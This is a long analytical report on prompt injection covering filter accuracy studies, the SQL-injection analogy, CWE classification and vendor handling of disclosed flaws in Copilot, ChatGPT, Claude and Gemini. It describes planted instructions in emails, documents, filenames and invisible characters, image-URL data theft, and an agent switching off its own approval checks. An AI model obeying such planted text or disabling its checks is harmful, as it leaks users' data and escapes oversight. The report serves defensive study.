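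Akhi also trained a new filter. Its accuracy was 100 per cent on a random sample of the training pool, but 75.5 per cent on a test made up largely of attack types that Akhi had withheld from training. The filter did especially badly on instructions hidden in encoded text. Adding 24 examples of the two main missing types raised accuracy on those types and harmless prompts from 66.7 to 96.5 per cent.

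On new kinds of encoding, this repair raised the filter's detection rate for malicious messages from 23.3 to 96.0 per cent, but it also raised the false positive rate for harmless encoded messages from 8.0 to 90.7 per cent. The training data contained no harmless encoded text, so the filter learned to treat encoding itself as an attack.

Shire and Kim found much the same problem with text about security. A filter that did almost perfectly on ordinary test data blocked about a third of harmless prompts on security-related subjects. No threshold on any of the three kinds of classifier they tested kept detection high while wrongly flagging 10 per cent or fewer of those prompts. The prompts were chosen to be difficult, so the rate would be lower in an ordinary mailbox, though perhaps not for the company's security team, whose emails regularly discuss attacks.

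### Three causes of a missed attack

Some attacks get through because the filter's label doesn't cover them. Meta's rule for Prompt Guard 2 doesn't count a polite emailed instruction to forward the sales figures as malicious, so letting it through is the correct output. A better threshold won't fix this. The developer has to change the rule and relabel the data, or use another tool for those attacks.

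Fomin's experiments with the judge come closest to directly testing whether naming an attack affects its detection. In a smaller test, the judge caught 11.0 per cent of indirect injections and wrongly flagged 1.4 per cent of harmless prompts when given a general instruction. With an instruction that named indirect injection, it caught 23.5 per cent and wrongly flagged 0.5 per cent of harmless prompts. Both rates improved, but the judge still missed about three quarters of the attacks. Three worked examples raised detection more than the name did, to 46.0 per cent, but false positives rose to 3.5 per cent.

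In other cases the label covers the attack but the training data doesn't represent it. Akhi's filter had the right definition for encoded attacks but failed because its training data contained none. The data also has to include harmless encoded text, or the filter will block every encoded message. Unrepresentative data can also lead to a badly set threshold. Biswas tested a language model as a judge, and it usually scored planted commands higher than harmless documents, with an AUC of 0.909. It still missed 80.5 per cent of the planted commands because its threshold had been set on a different kind of prompt and was too high.

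Attacks are hardest to catch when the filter never receives the information it needs. If the user and the stranger can send the same sentence, a text-only filter can't tell them apart, whatever labels or data it was trained on. Fomin couldn't run Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard on one set of attacks against agents because the filters' input formats have no place for descriptions of the agent's tools. The probe, which could access those descriptions through the language model, caught about 99 per cent of that set on Llama-3.1-8B. The same method caught none of it on a smaller model, so supplying the information isn't always enough.

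These causes can occur together, and a low detection rate doesn't show which one is responsible. Prompt Guard 2's 37.3 per cent detection rate on indirect injection could reflect its narrow label, its training data and the lack of any record of who wrote the text. To separate these causes, a researcher would have to retrain the filter with a broader label, then with more varied examples, then with the source of each text, and measure the change each time. None of these studies did that for Prompt Guard 2.

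The experiments show gaps in what filters cover, but not that confused buyers caused those gaps or that anyone deployed the wrong filter because of its name. The researchers ran filters on prompts and counted the results, without asking who had bought the filters or what buyers thought the filters did. The detection rates would be the same for a company that understood the terms perfectly.

The Hugging Face complaint about clouds comes closer, because a real user misunderstood a label, but the documented result was a false alarm during testing rather than a missed attack. Even well-informed buyers have little evidence for judging many commercial products. *Evaluating the efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions* identified 13 security tools in 2024 but could test only seven, because makers of closed products declined to take part or never joined the study.

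## The comparison with SQL injection and the repairs it suggests

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, which developers can stop completely without having to recognise attacks. The name suggests a similar repair for prompt injection, which would be better than a filter because a filter can stop only the attacks it recognises. Security specialists disagree about whether the comparison helps developers or leads them to expect a repair that doesn't exist.

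### How a parameterised query stops SQL injection

Suppose a webmail service has a page where users search their messages by sender. The software turns the name a user types into a query in SQL, the language most databases use. When Alice searches for Bob, the software sends the database this:

`SELECT subject FROM messages WHERE owner = 'alice' AND sender = 'bob'`

Alice typed only the word "bob". The quotation marks around it show the database where the name begins and ends, but Alice can type quotation marks too. If she enters `' OR 'a' = 'a`, the query becomes:

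`SELECT subject FROM messages WHERE owner = 'alice' AND sender = '' OR 'a' = 'a'`

Alice's first quotation mark ends the name early, and the database treats the rest as part of the command. Since "a" always equals "a", every message meets the condition, and she gets the subject lines of everybody's mail.

A parameterised query prevents this. The developer writes a placeholder where the name will go, and the software sends the name to the database separately. The database works out the structure of the command before it uses the name, so the name can't change it. With Alice's text, the database now searches for a sender whose name is literally `' OR 'a' = 'a` and finds nobody. This protection doesn't depend on detecting attacks, so rewording the attack doesn't help.

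### Why the same repair fails for a model

David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), calls the comparison dangerous in a December 2025 post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, but accepts that the attacks look alike. A job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV gets a recruiter's model to obey text that should have been only data, much as Alice did with the database.

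The difference is in how the software handles text. A database engine carries out instructions but only stores data or uses it in a query, so a developer can keep the two apart. A language model takes in one sequence of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, without distinguishing instructions from data.

The developer of the email assistant therefore has no separate channel for the stranger's email. The closest equivalent to a SQL placeholder is the role marker that labels a passage as tool output, but Ye and colleagues found that such labels only weakly affect how models treat the passage. David C concludes that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" the way SQL injection can be.

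This argument rules out a guarantee, but not a failure rate as low as GPT-6 Astra's in OpenAI's tests. Even at that rate, a stranger who sends enough different emails may eventually find one that works, whereas Alice could type into a parameterised search box a million times without seeing an extra message.

### What the NCSC recommends instead

David C suggests thinking of prompt injection as a "confused deputy" problem, an older kind of attack in which somebody who lacks a privilege gets a program that has it to act for them. Here, a stranger who can't search the user's mailbox gets the assistant to do it. Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, for instance by making it check whose authority each request rests on. But David C thinks nobody can remove the risk from a language model, so he calls it "inherently confusable". His description resembles the authority definition of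 Siu and colleagues, and it draws attention to what the assistant can do rather than how the attack is worded.

His main recommendation is to limit those abilities with ordinary code that doesn't depend on the model's judgement. If the assistant can call a tool, developers should assume that an attacker could do the worst that direct access to it would allow. He repeats a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's level. An assistant reading a stranger's email should therefore be unable to search the mailbox or send anything.

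That rule would have protected the sales figures, but it would also make the assistant less useful. A user may want it to answer a supplier's question with a figure from last month's correspondence, which requires the assistant to read an outsider's text and then use private data. The developer would have to split the task into isolated parts or ask the user to approve each step. They would also have to block every route by which data could leave the system, including image addresses like the one in the Superhuman case.

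David C accepts that marking outside text as data can make an attack harder. He is wary of blocking known phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly. He is also wary of any product whose maker claims it can "stop" prompt injection. He recommends logging the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls. Attackers usually need several tries, so a run of failed tool calls may reveal an attack early. Some risk will remain, and a language model may be a poor choice for a system that can't tolerate it.

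### What the comparison gets right

Willison chose the name because both attacks arise when an application joins untrusted user input to trusted code, as he explains in the passage that maxime.sh reposts. The search page and the email assistant both have this fault. The comparison therefore implies that the design of the application matters, and that the assistant's developer can't leave the whole problem to the model's maker.

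The comparison also shows how much damage an attack can do. David C notes that SQL injection through an innocent field on a web page can let an attacker read or change an entire database. Developers have long limited that damage by giving the search page a database account that can read only the data the page needs. The same precaution works for an assistant's tools, whether or not the model can tell instructions from data.

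People can use the comparison without expecting a complete fix. Promptfoo tells readers to think of prompt injection as "SQL injection for natural language", but also warns that no current model or filter reliably separates instructions from data, and recommends restricting privileges and outgoing connections. David C himself uses the history of SQL injection as a warning. Developers built databases into many websites before dealing with the flaw, attacks peaked around 2010, and defaults improved only after a decade of leaks. He fears the same will happen as companies add language models to their products.

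The two sides agree about the cause and largely about what to do, but they differ on what a developer will infer from the name. As evidence, David C says that many security professionals he has talked to, with experience of web applications, assumed the two flaws were conceptually similar. The NCSC doesn't sell filters, which makes this more credible than a vendor's complaint. But he doesn't name a system that somebody built badly because of the comparison.

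### CWE-77 and CWE-1427

The comparison has also shaped the public registers of software flaws. A reported vulnerability may get a CVE number, which identifies that one flaw, and one or more CWE numbers, which identify the kinds of weakness behind it. MITRE maintains the CWE list.

The full name of CWE-77, or command injection, is "Improper Neutralization of Special Elements used in a Command". A special element is something like Alice's quotation mark, and neutralising it means removing it or making it harmless. MITRE notes that people often use "command injection" to mean the injection of operating system commands, which has its own number, CWE-78.

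Before prompt injection had its own CWE number, MITRE added it to CWE-77 as an example in version 4.15 of the CWE list. The example, which GCVE's *CWE-77* reproduces, is a chatbot that explains the difference between two CWE numbers. MITRE included it because the prompt "effectively acts as a command" to the chatbot.

In November 2024, MITRE added CWE-1427, "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting", as a subtype of CWE-77. According to *CWE-1427*, the weakness exists when a product builds prompts from outside data in a way that prevents the model from distinguishing the user's input from the developer's directives. The entry's title keeps the word "neutralization" from CWE-77, although an attack on a model needs no special elements. The email requesting the sales figures can consist entirely of ordinary words.

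The recommended repairs also resemble those for older kinds of injection. In the January 2026 version, MITRE rated the effectiveness of sanitising users' input so that it contains no "intentionally misleading or dangerous characters" as "High". It gave only "Moderate" to building the prompt so that the model can distinguish the user's text from the developer's. David C, by contrast, warns developers not to rely on removing known bad content.

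Sanitising does work in MITRE's chatbot example. An attacker adds an instruction to write a pirate poem after one of the CWE numbers, and the repaired program rejects any input that isn't "CWE-" followed by digits. This rule works because valid input always has that format. An email can contain almost anything, so the assistant's developer can't write an equivalent rule.

A second example is an agent that tells jokes and has a secret token in its system prompt. MITRE first suggests instructing the model not to reveal the token, and says this "significantly" reduces the risk. It then recommends keeping secrets out of the prompt, which is much better because it works even when the model fails to follow its instructions.

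CWE-1427 is therefore better evidence for David C's concern than his conversations are. An official catalogue classifies prompt injection with command injection and gives its highest rating to the repair that suits command injection. However, the entry doesn't show that any developer followed this advice and was harmed as a result.

The entry is also unclear about which attacks it covers. Its description includes a warning about external sources such as Wikipedia, which suggests that it covers indirect injection. But according to a note for people assigning CWE numbers, indirect prompt injection or jailbreaking might need a different number, which the note doesn't specify. One candidate is CWE-441, to which David C links his description of the confused deputy. Another is CWE-349, for accepting untrusted data along with trusted data, which appears with CWE-1427 in one recent record of a flaw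 in a coding agent.

### How people assign the numbers

In early December 2026, *CWE-1427*, a page from CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, listed 32 vulnerabilities under that number. Two of the first ten listed have "indirect prompt injection" in their titles, despite MITRE's note. A third lets members of a project plant instructions in the project's title or task descriptions, which a coding agent then reads. Another is a direct injection, in which users get a chat assistant to reveal its system prompt.

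Two of the ten have nothing to do with language models. One concerns IBM's operating system, IBM i, and the other an installer from Johnson Controls. In both, an attacker can get the software to load the wrong code. The people who filed them probably meant CWE-427, the number for that kind of weakness, and typed an extra digit. The Johnson Controls description now attributes the flaw to "input used for LLM prompting", so even a careful reader could mistake it for an attack on a model.

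Most prompt injections seem to get numbers other than CWE-1427. In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) collected 295 GitHub security advisories, published between January 2025 and January 2026, that mention language-model components. They labelled 100 of them by hand, using OWASP's 2025 categories, and found prompt injection in 18. Five of the 18 had CWE-77 and four had CWE-79, the number for planting scripts in web pages. CWE-1427 isn't among the numbers they list as appearing with prompt injection at least four times, so at most three of the 18 had it.

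*Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) started with 2,888 vulnerabilities in open-source AI software. The records didn't reliably show which ones depended on a model's behaviour, so five researchers read them and found 41 that did. About two thirds of the 41 were classified as CWE-94 (code injection), CWE-89 (SQL injection), CWE-77, or CWE-74 (injection in general).

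These older labels can be accurate. In 20 of the 41 cases, the model wrote code or an expression that the application then ran. "Code injection" correctly describes that last step, and a developer can infer from it that the repair is to stop running the model's output or to isolate it. This is often more dependable than trying to make the model ignore hostile text. But nobody can use the CWE numbers to count prompt injections or find similar cases.

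The resemblance to SQL injection can still mislead developers, even when the attack reaches a database. In seven of the cases Ma and colleagues studied, an attacker got the model to write a harmful database query. A parameterised query stops a user's input from changing a command the developer has already written. In these cases the model writes the command itself, so parameterising wouldn't help, and the developer has to restrict what the database account can do.

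Such flaws also proved hard to repair automatically. Ma and colleagues tried 20 combinations of repair agent and model, and 16 of them fixed no cases in at least one category. The hardest categories were generated queries, agent actions, and the display of model output. The models tested included GPT-5.2-Codex, so current ones may do better.

Neither study measured whether two people would give the same flaw the same CWE number, but one example suggests they might not. CVE-2024-5184 is a direct prompt injection that made an email analysis product leak its system prompts. CVE Find's *CWE-77 Detail* lists it as an example of command injection, while its *CWE-1427 Detail* (2024) lists it under the newer number. Both listings can be right because one weakness is a subtype of the other, but a search for only one of the numbers could miss such a case.

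Some prompt injections never get a CVE number. Minutes of the CVE Board describe a draft playbook to clarify when flaws in AI systems should receive one. According to *No CVE, No Problem*, a page from the security company Zafran, the working group's early view was that an injection that only evades detection generally shouldn't qualify, while one that exposes personal data can. CVE counts therefore leave out an unknown number of attacks.

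### EchoLeak, GitHub Copilot and Cursor

Three vulnerabilities from 2025 show how differently a prompt injection can appear in the records. The severity scores run from 0 to 10.

| | Microsoft 365 Copilot | GitHub Copilot | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE number | CVE-2025-32711 | CVE-2025-53773 | CVE-2025-54132 |
| What could the attacker do? | Steal private data by sending an email | Run commands on a developer's computer | Send out data through images in diagrams |
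| Name | "EchoLeak", "LLM scope violation" or "AI command injection" | Prompt injection, recorded as command injection | Prompt injection |
| Weakness recorded | CWE-77, later CWE-74 | CWE-77 | None given by Promptfoo |
| Severity | 9.3 (Microsoft) or 7.5 (NVD) | 7.8 | 4.4 |
| Control changed | Not specified; Microsoft updated its service | Not specified; the agent had been able to turn off approval for its own actions | Not specified; earlier versions loaded remote images in chat |

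EchoLeak closely resembles the theft of the sales figures. Goldman (2025) reported in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* that an attacker could send an innocent-looking email with hidden instructions. Copilot would read it, search the user's internal files for sensitive data and hide where the instructions had come from. The user didn't have to click anything. Microsoft said it had fixed the flaw before it affected any customers.

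Aim Security, the startup that found the flaw, classed it as an "LLM scope violation", in which a model accesses or exposes data it is not authorised to handle. Microsoft called it "AI command injection" in the CVE record. Aim's term describes the harm, while Microsoft's describes the method. Neither contains the words "prompt injection".

Microsoft also changed the weakness number from CWE-77 to CWE-74 on 20 February 2026. The old number appears in INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a Spanish government copy of the record, and the change appears in the history in yack.one's *CVE-2025-32711*. MITRE's *CWE-77* allows the old number for real vulnerabilities after careful review, but MITRE's *CWE-74* discourages using the new one for them because the category is so abstract. Microsoft therefore replaced a doubtful label with a vague one, although CWE-1427 had been available since before the flaw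 was found. It may have avoided CWE-1427 because of the note about indirect injection. The change couldn't have affected the repair, which Microsoft had finished eight months earlier.

The two severity scores differ because Microsoft and the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) assessed the damage differently. According to GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), both rate the loss of confidentiality as high and find that the attacker needs no privileges. Microsoft's score also includes some loss of data integrity and harm beyond the vulnerable component. NVD's score includes neither, so it is 7.5, which is "high" rather than "critical".

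A label like CWE-77 can leave readers unable to tell what happened. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59286* (2025) describes another leak from Copilot as command injection, with the same 9.3 score. That description fits either a prompt injection or an ordinary flaw in how the software handles commands, and the two need different repairs.

The other two vulnerabilities were in coding tools. According to Promptfoo, a prompt could get GitHub Copilot's agent to change an editor setting so that its actions no longer needed the user's approval, and then to run commands. "Command injection" fits this case better than EchoLeak, since the attack ended by running real commands. Microsoft patched the flaw in August 2025. In Cursor, an attacker could place remote images in a diagram, and the editor would send data out when it loaded them in the chat window. Cursor 1.3 fixed this. The data left in much the same way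 as in the Superhuman case, and blocking that route doesn't require the model to recognise an attack.

### Promptfoo's claim about breaches in 2025

Promptfoo blames "several 2025 breaches" on using the same defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. It says the flaws in Cursor and GitHub Copilot show how "misclassified attack vectors lead to inadequate defenses".

Promptfoo cites only those two cases and doesn't establish that either was a breach. Both were vulnerabilities that the makers fixed, and Promptfoo names no victim or stolen data. The possibility that many attacks go unrecorded isn't evidence for the particular breaches Promptfoo has in mind.

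Promptfoo also doesn't describe any misclassification. To support its claim, it would have to show that the makers of Cursor or GitHub Copilot mistook prompt injection for jailbreaking and so relied on defences against jailbreaks. It doesn't report what the companies believed or which defences they chose. It summarises both cases as demonstrating "prompt injection escalating from text generation to actual system compromise", which describes only successful injection.

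The weakness numbers can't fill this gap. GitHub Copilot's flaw is labeled CWE-77, which some people would consider the wrong category. But the label describes a flaw that already existed, so a poor label can't explain why the original control was missing, though it might affect how others defend themselves later.

Simple oversight explains both flaws at least as well. A developer could know the difference between jailbreaking and prompt injection and still forget that a diagram can load an image, or that an agent with permission to edit files can edit its own settings. Promptfoo recommends blocking outgoing connections and requiring approval for sensitive actions, which is good advice for both products whatever caused the flaws.

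EchoLeak, which Promptfoo doesn't cite, gives some evidence against Promptfoo's explanation, because the attack worked even though Microsoft evidently knew that outsiders might plant instructions. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Goldman that Microsoft had tried to block this sort of attack at several points and failed because AI is so unpredictable and offers so many ways in.

But Gruss also said that the repair took five months, which he considered very long. Microsoft tried a fix in April 2025 and found further problems in May. He attributed part of the delay to finding the right teams and teaching them about a new kind of vulnerability. This is one person's account, and his company sells protection for AI agents. It suggests that unfamiliarity with an attack can slow its repair, though Gruss doesn't say that anyone at Microsoft had mistaken it for a jailbreak.

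## Security reports that vendors closed as safety issues or social engineering

Microsoft took a long time to fix EchoLeak, but it accepted that the flaw was a security problem. Vendors have closed other reports of prompt attacks without a fix, saying the problem was a model safety issue or social engineering (tricking people rather than breaking into software).

### What happens to a report

A vendor first triages a vulnerability report, deciding whether it is in scope, how serious it is and who will handle it. Many vendors receive reports through HackerOne or Bugcrowd, companies that run reporting sites and reward ("bounty") programmes for researchers. Reports accepted as security matters go to engineers who follow a disclosure process. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), for example, Anthropic undertakes to confirm a vulnerability, repair it as far as feasible and work with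 the researcher on when to publish. Anthropic asks people to send "safety issues, 'jailbreaks,' and similar concerns" to a separate email address, and its promises to confirm and repair apply only to vulnerabilities.

Vendors have good reasons to handle safety reports separately from security reports. When a user gets a model to explain how to make a weapon, the fix is more training or a better filter, which is usually the job of staff outside the security team. Any user can also produce large numbers of objectionable replies, and a security team that had to investigate them would have less time for break-ins.

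A researcher's report that the stranger's email got the assistant to send out the sales figures fits both routes. It describes a model that obeyed text it should have ignored, and also private data leaving an account. Both descriptions are accurate, but the first person to read the report has to choose one, perhaps in a few minutes.

### Planted memories in ChatGPT

In 2024 ChatGPT gained a long-term memory. The model saves facts about the user by calling a tool, and the application adds them to the context window of later conversations. The security researcher Johann Rehberger found that text written by a stranger could make the model call the same tool. In a post on his blog, Embrace The Red, he describes attacks through a Google document, an uploaded image and a web page. The document attack worked easily, and each instruction in the document became a memory. The web page attack failed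 at first, then worked some of the time. An attacker could also delete every saved memory.

Rehberger reported this in May 2024. OpenAI closed the report as a "Model Safety Issue" and did not consider it a security vulnerability. He objected that the attack changes data in the user's profile and affects all future conversations. Security engineers normally count unauthorised changes to data as a breach of its integrity, so he was using "security vulnerability" in its ordinary sense.

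OpenAI's decision is understandable too. The report showed false memories but no theft, and the underlying weakness was that the model followed instructions from an untrusted source. In a later statement quoted in Movieguide's *ChatGPT Security Breach*, OpenAI called prompt injection "an area of ongoing research" and said it addresses new techniques either in the model itself or through defences in the application.

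In June 2024 Rehberger sent OpenAI a demonstration of data theft, in which a hostile web page planted an instruction in ChatGPT's memory. The instruction made ChatGPT leak the user's messages through the address of an invisible image, much as in the Superhuman case. Because it stayed in memory, the leak continued in every new conversation. OpenAI fixed the macOS app in September.

The "Model Safety Issue" label cannot explain most of the delay. OpenAI took 17 months to close the image route, and the ticket with that label existed for only the last four. According to the timeline in Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, Rehberger reported the route in April 2023. OpenAI had recognised it as worth closing by December 2023, when it added a check on image addresses, but only to the web version. The iPhone app remained open to the attack, and the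 macOS and Android apps came out in 2024 with the same vulnerability.

The label more plausibly explains what OpenAI left unfixed. The September fix closed only the image route for stealing messages, so a website could still plant false memories. Rehberger had recommended that ChatGPT stop calling tools automatically once untrusted content enters a conversation, or let the user decide first. But OpenAI left the planting possible even after it had accepted the related report and fixed the leak. It may instead have thought false memories less serious than stolen messages, or found them harder to prevent.

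### The Files API and Claude Cowork

In October 2025 Rehberger examined a new feature that let Claude's code-running tool use the network. By default the tool could reach only a short list of approved addresses, mostly sources of software packages. One address belonged to Anthropic's API, which lets other programs use the company's services and upload files.

Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* describes an attack in which instructions planted in a document got Claude to save the user's latest conversation to a file and upload it to Anthropic. The file went to the attacker's account because the instructions supplied the attacker's access key. Each upload could carry up to 30 megabytes. Claude often refused, apparently because the key looked suspicious, until Rehberger made the instructions seem more harmless.

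Rehberger reported the flaw through HackerOne on 25 October. An hour later the ticket was closed as "explicitly out of scope" because the flaw was considered a model safety issue. Rehberger disagreed. He wrote that safety protects users from accidents while security protects them from adversaries, and he considered this a security issue because the default network setting let private data out.

Vendors don't distinguish safety from security the way Rehberger does. By his rule, every jailbreak would be a security matter, because a person who jailbreaks a model to get a weapon recipe is an adversary. Vendors generally treat jailbreaks as safety matters because the harm comes from what the model says. Rehberger's case against Anthropic holds without this rule, because data went from one customer's account to another's, which is a security failure on almost any definition.

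On 30 October Anthropic told him that such flaws were in scope and that closing his report had been a "process hiccup". According to SecurityWeek, he had already published the attack by then, so publicity may have prompted Anthropic to reconsider.

Anthropic (2026) keeps old versions of its disclosure rules on HackerOne, and the version in force that October suggests how the mistake could happen. It covered "technical vulnerabilities" such as misconfigurations and SQL injection, excluded "adversarial testing of our models" and "content issues with model prompts and responses", and didn't mention prompt injection. A triager could read the report as being about an approved list that was too permissive, which is a misconfiguration, or about a document that manipulated Claude, which sounds like adversarial testing. Anthropic kept both exclusions word for word until it replaced the rules in May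 2026, so later triagers faced the same choice unless staff had new internal instructions.

This case comes very close to showing that a name created a risk. The vendor miscategorized the report and closed it as a result, then reversed the decision when it reconsidered the category, although the flaw had not changed.

Correcting the category did not fix the vulnerability. Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an agent for everyday office work, in January 2026. Two days later, on 14 January by Willison's dating, PromptArmor showed that files could be stolen from it by the same route. In PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, a user connects a folder of property documents and uploads a file with hidden instructions. Cowork then uploads a loan document containing financial figures and partial Social Security numbers to the attacker's Anthropic account, without anyone having to approve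 it. PromptArmor used the small Claude Haiku model for this, but in another test it also got the stronger Opus 4.5 to leak customer records.

PromptArmor described Rehberger's flaw as "acknowledged but not remediated". The company sells monitoring of AI products, but Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, confirms the main facts. It explains that Cowork's network control checked only where a request was going, and let the files through because the address was Anthropic's own. Willison (2026) linked Anthropic's explanation to the Files API attack he had covered earlier. Anthropic has since added a check inside Cowork that accepts API requests only if they carry the session's own credentials, so an attacker's key no longer works. This fix closely matches Rehberger's suggestion in October to let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account.

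At least 81 days passed between Rehberger's report and PromptArmor's demonstration. The report was wrongly closed for only five of those days, so the closure does not explain the rest of the gap. Anthropic's engineers say they had thought of the approved list as a filter on destinations, but it also granted access to every function available at each address. That explains the original design but not the gap, because the company knew about the attack by the end of October.

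Another possible reason is that Anthropic had partly left it to users to guard against the danger. Its documentation for the network feature already warned that someone could trick Claude into sending out data, and advised users to watch Claude and stop it if it behaved unexpectedly. Anthropic advised Cowork users to look out for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection". Willison, whom PromptArmor quotes, thought this advice was unfair to people who aren't programmers.

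Anthropic's own figures support him. Users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved about 93 per cent of the permission requests they saw, and the company's engineers write that a non-technical worker shouldn't have to judge whether a command is safe. A vendor that has warned its users may feel less pressure to act quickly, though nobody has shown that this happened here.

In July 2026 Willison described an attack in which Claude's web-reading tool leaked a user's name, home city and employer by following links on a hostile site. Anthropic did treat the leak as an ordinary bug and fixed it, but it paid no bounty, saying it had already found the flaw itself.

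### Hidden characters in Gemini

Google's dispute with the security company FireTail involved different words. It concerned "ASCII smuggling", which means hiding text in Unicode characters that are invisible on a screen but that a model can still read. *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini*, by FireTail researcher Viktor Markopoulos (writing as vict0ni), describes a calendar invitation that contained such characters. The user saw an event called "Meeting", while Gemini read the title as "Meeting. It is optional." Markopoulos could also replace the organiser's identity and the meeting link that Gemini gave the user, even if the user had not accepted the invitation.

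FireTail reported the attack on Gemini to Google on 18 September 2025, received a "no action" reply and then published its findings, according to Cyber Security News. BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability* reports that Google declined to act because the attack "can only result in social engineering". According to TechRadar's *Google says it won't fix this potentially concerning Gemini security issue*, Google's position is that responsibility therefore falls on the end user.

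Google's view of the calendar attacks' effect was reasonable. Gemini gave the user false information but didn't send out data or take an action, and the user still had to skip the meeting or click the link. Ordinary scam emails work the same way, and email providers don't treat each one as a flaw in their software.

But the usual advice about scams, to look carefully, wouldn't help here, because a user who opened the calendar event would find nothing wrong with it. The attacker deceives the assistant, which then passes the false information to a person who trusts it. A fix was also available, since FireTail found that ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude appeared to remove the characters, while Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek did not. FireTail has built detection for this attack, so it has an interest in the matter, but its comparison makes it hard to argue that the problem is an unavoidable limit of language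 models.

An attack that really is social engineering can still need a technical fix. In February 2026 an Anthropic researcher tested the company's staff by emailing an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine setup work but included a step that sent out the employee's cloud credentials. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 runs. Although the employee had been tricked, Anthropic's engineers concluded that the only dependable defence was to restrict which files the agent could read and where it could send data. They call the attack a "direct prompt injection" because the text came from the user, even though the user was not the attacker.

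Microsoft's response to an earlier attack suggests that the effect mattered more than the technique. In January and February 2024, Rehberger reported a chain of techniques, including hidden characters, that let a malicious email steal a user's other emails through Microsoft 365 Copilot. According to Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot*, Microsoft's security response centre handled the report and later cleared it for publication. FireTail's calendar attack showed Google a false meeting. If it had shown stolen mail, Google might have answered differently, in which case "social engineering" was mainly Google's way of saying that the harm was small.

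### Microsoft's security boundary

Microsoft has also rejected reports without calling them safety issues or social engineering. In January 2026, news sites covered a dispute over four flaws that the engineer John Russell said he had found in Copilot. According to the IT company TecnetOne, they were direct and indirect prompt injections that exposed the system prompt, a way to upload forbidden file types by encoding them as text, and a way to run commands inside Copilot's isolated Linux environment. Microsoft closed the cases and, according to the site HackingPassion, said that they "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities".

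According to TecnetOne, Microsoft's reasons were that the behaviour crossed no defined security boundary, affected only the user's own session, and gave nobody access to data or powers they weren't entitled to. These reasons are fairly convincing for the flaws as described. A user who gets a banned file into their own session has broken a rule but hasn't reached anyone else's data, and running commands in an isolated environment is a problem mainly if the user can escape it. OWASP says a leaked system prompt matters only if it holds secrets or the application relies on it for protection.

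Russell answered that the weakness can't be inherent in language models, because Claude refuses some inputs that Copilot accepts. This is a good reply to the claim that the behaviour is unavoidable, but it doesn't address Microsoft's argument that the behaviour harmed nobody outside the session.

Microsoft does repair prompt attacks that reach someone else's data. It patched another Copilot attack that could take a user's conversation history and personal details after a single click, according to a HackingPassion article that also discusses Russell's reports. Later in 2026, according to CPO Magazine's *“SearchLeak” Copilot Vulnerability Chain*, Microsoft rated another data-theft attack critical, gave it a CVE number and patched it. That attack combined three flaws, none of them very worrying alone. A vendor that judges each report by its effect could have rejected all three if they had been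 reported separately.

The boundary is harder to draw when a user has agreed to trust something. In *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename*, the security company Tenable showed that the name of a file in a coding project could carry instructions to GitHub Copilot Chat. The agent followed them to a script in the project and ran it, which sent the contents of a file on the developer's computer to an outside website. The attack didn't work every time, and some steps needed the user's approval.

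On 3 October 2025 Microsoft decided that the reported behaviour was not a vulnerability. It said the behaviour matched the intended design of Workspace Trust, the feature in its code editor that lets users decide whether to trust a project. The argument has some force, because a hostile project can harm a developer who trusts it even without AI. Tenable replied, in effect, that people approve an agent's actions quickly without fully understanding them, which is consistent with Anthropic's figure of 93 per cent.

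Anthropic similarly distinguishes between what happens before and after a user agrees to trust a folder. It accepted three reports about Claude Code, received between mid-2025 and January 2026, in which a project's code ran before the user had answered the trust prompt. It fixed all three by making the software wait for the answer. Engineers can disagree about what should happen after the user says yes without anyone having misnamed the attack.

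Communication problems, rather than the classification, took up most of the 86 days between Tenable's first contact with GitHub, on 9 July, and the decision. Tenable spent 28 days looking for a way to report the flaw, because GitHub insisted on HackerOne and Tenable said it couldn't use the site. Microsoft's requests for screenshots or a video went unseen for another 29 days, until Tenable logged in to the reporting portal.

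Tenable's exchange with OpenAI was even less productive. ChatGPT read web pages through a separate model, SearchGPT, which had no access to the user's memories. Tenable found that a comment on a web page could get SearchGPT to write instructions into its answer. ChatGPT treated that answer as trusted and followed the instructions, so an attacker could plant memories and leak existing ones despite the isolation.

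Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* includes a log of the company's correspondence with OpenAI, which began on 23 December 2024. OpenAI referred Tenable to Bugcrowd three times, once adding that this was the only way it could help, before a staff member confirmed that Tenable already had the right address. Tenable sent the full report on 30 December and asked for an update six times between 12 January and 16 March 2025, but the log contains no reply. OpenAI appears never to have classified the flaw, as a safety issue or otherwise. Tenable published a wider set of seven ChatGPT vulnerabilities and techniques in November 2025, and OpenText Cybersecurity Community's *Researchers Find ChatGPT Vulnerabilities That Let Attackers Trick AI Into Leaking Data* reports that OpenAI had fixed some of them by then.

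### How far the label caused each delay

A label causes a delay if the vendor would have acted sooner on the same evidence under a different label. The table lists the cases by how clearly they meet this standard, starting with the clearest.

| Report | Vendor's reason | Control that was missing | Did the label cause the delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Files API | Model safety, so out of scope | A check on whose account receives an upload | Yes, for five days |
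| OpenAI, planted memories | "Model Safety Issue" | A barrier between untrusted content and the memory tool | Possibly, for the planting but not the image route |
| Google, hidden characters | Social engineering | Removal of invisible characters | Unclear, since the label may only restate a judgement of low harm |
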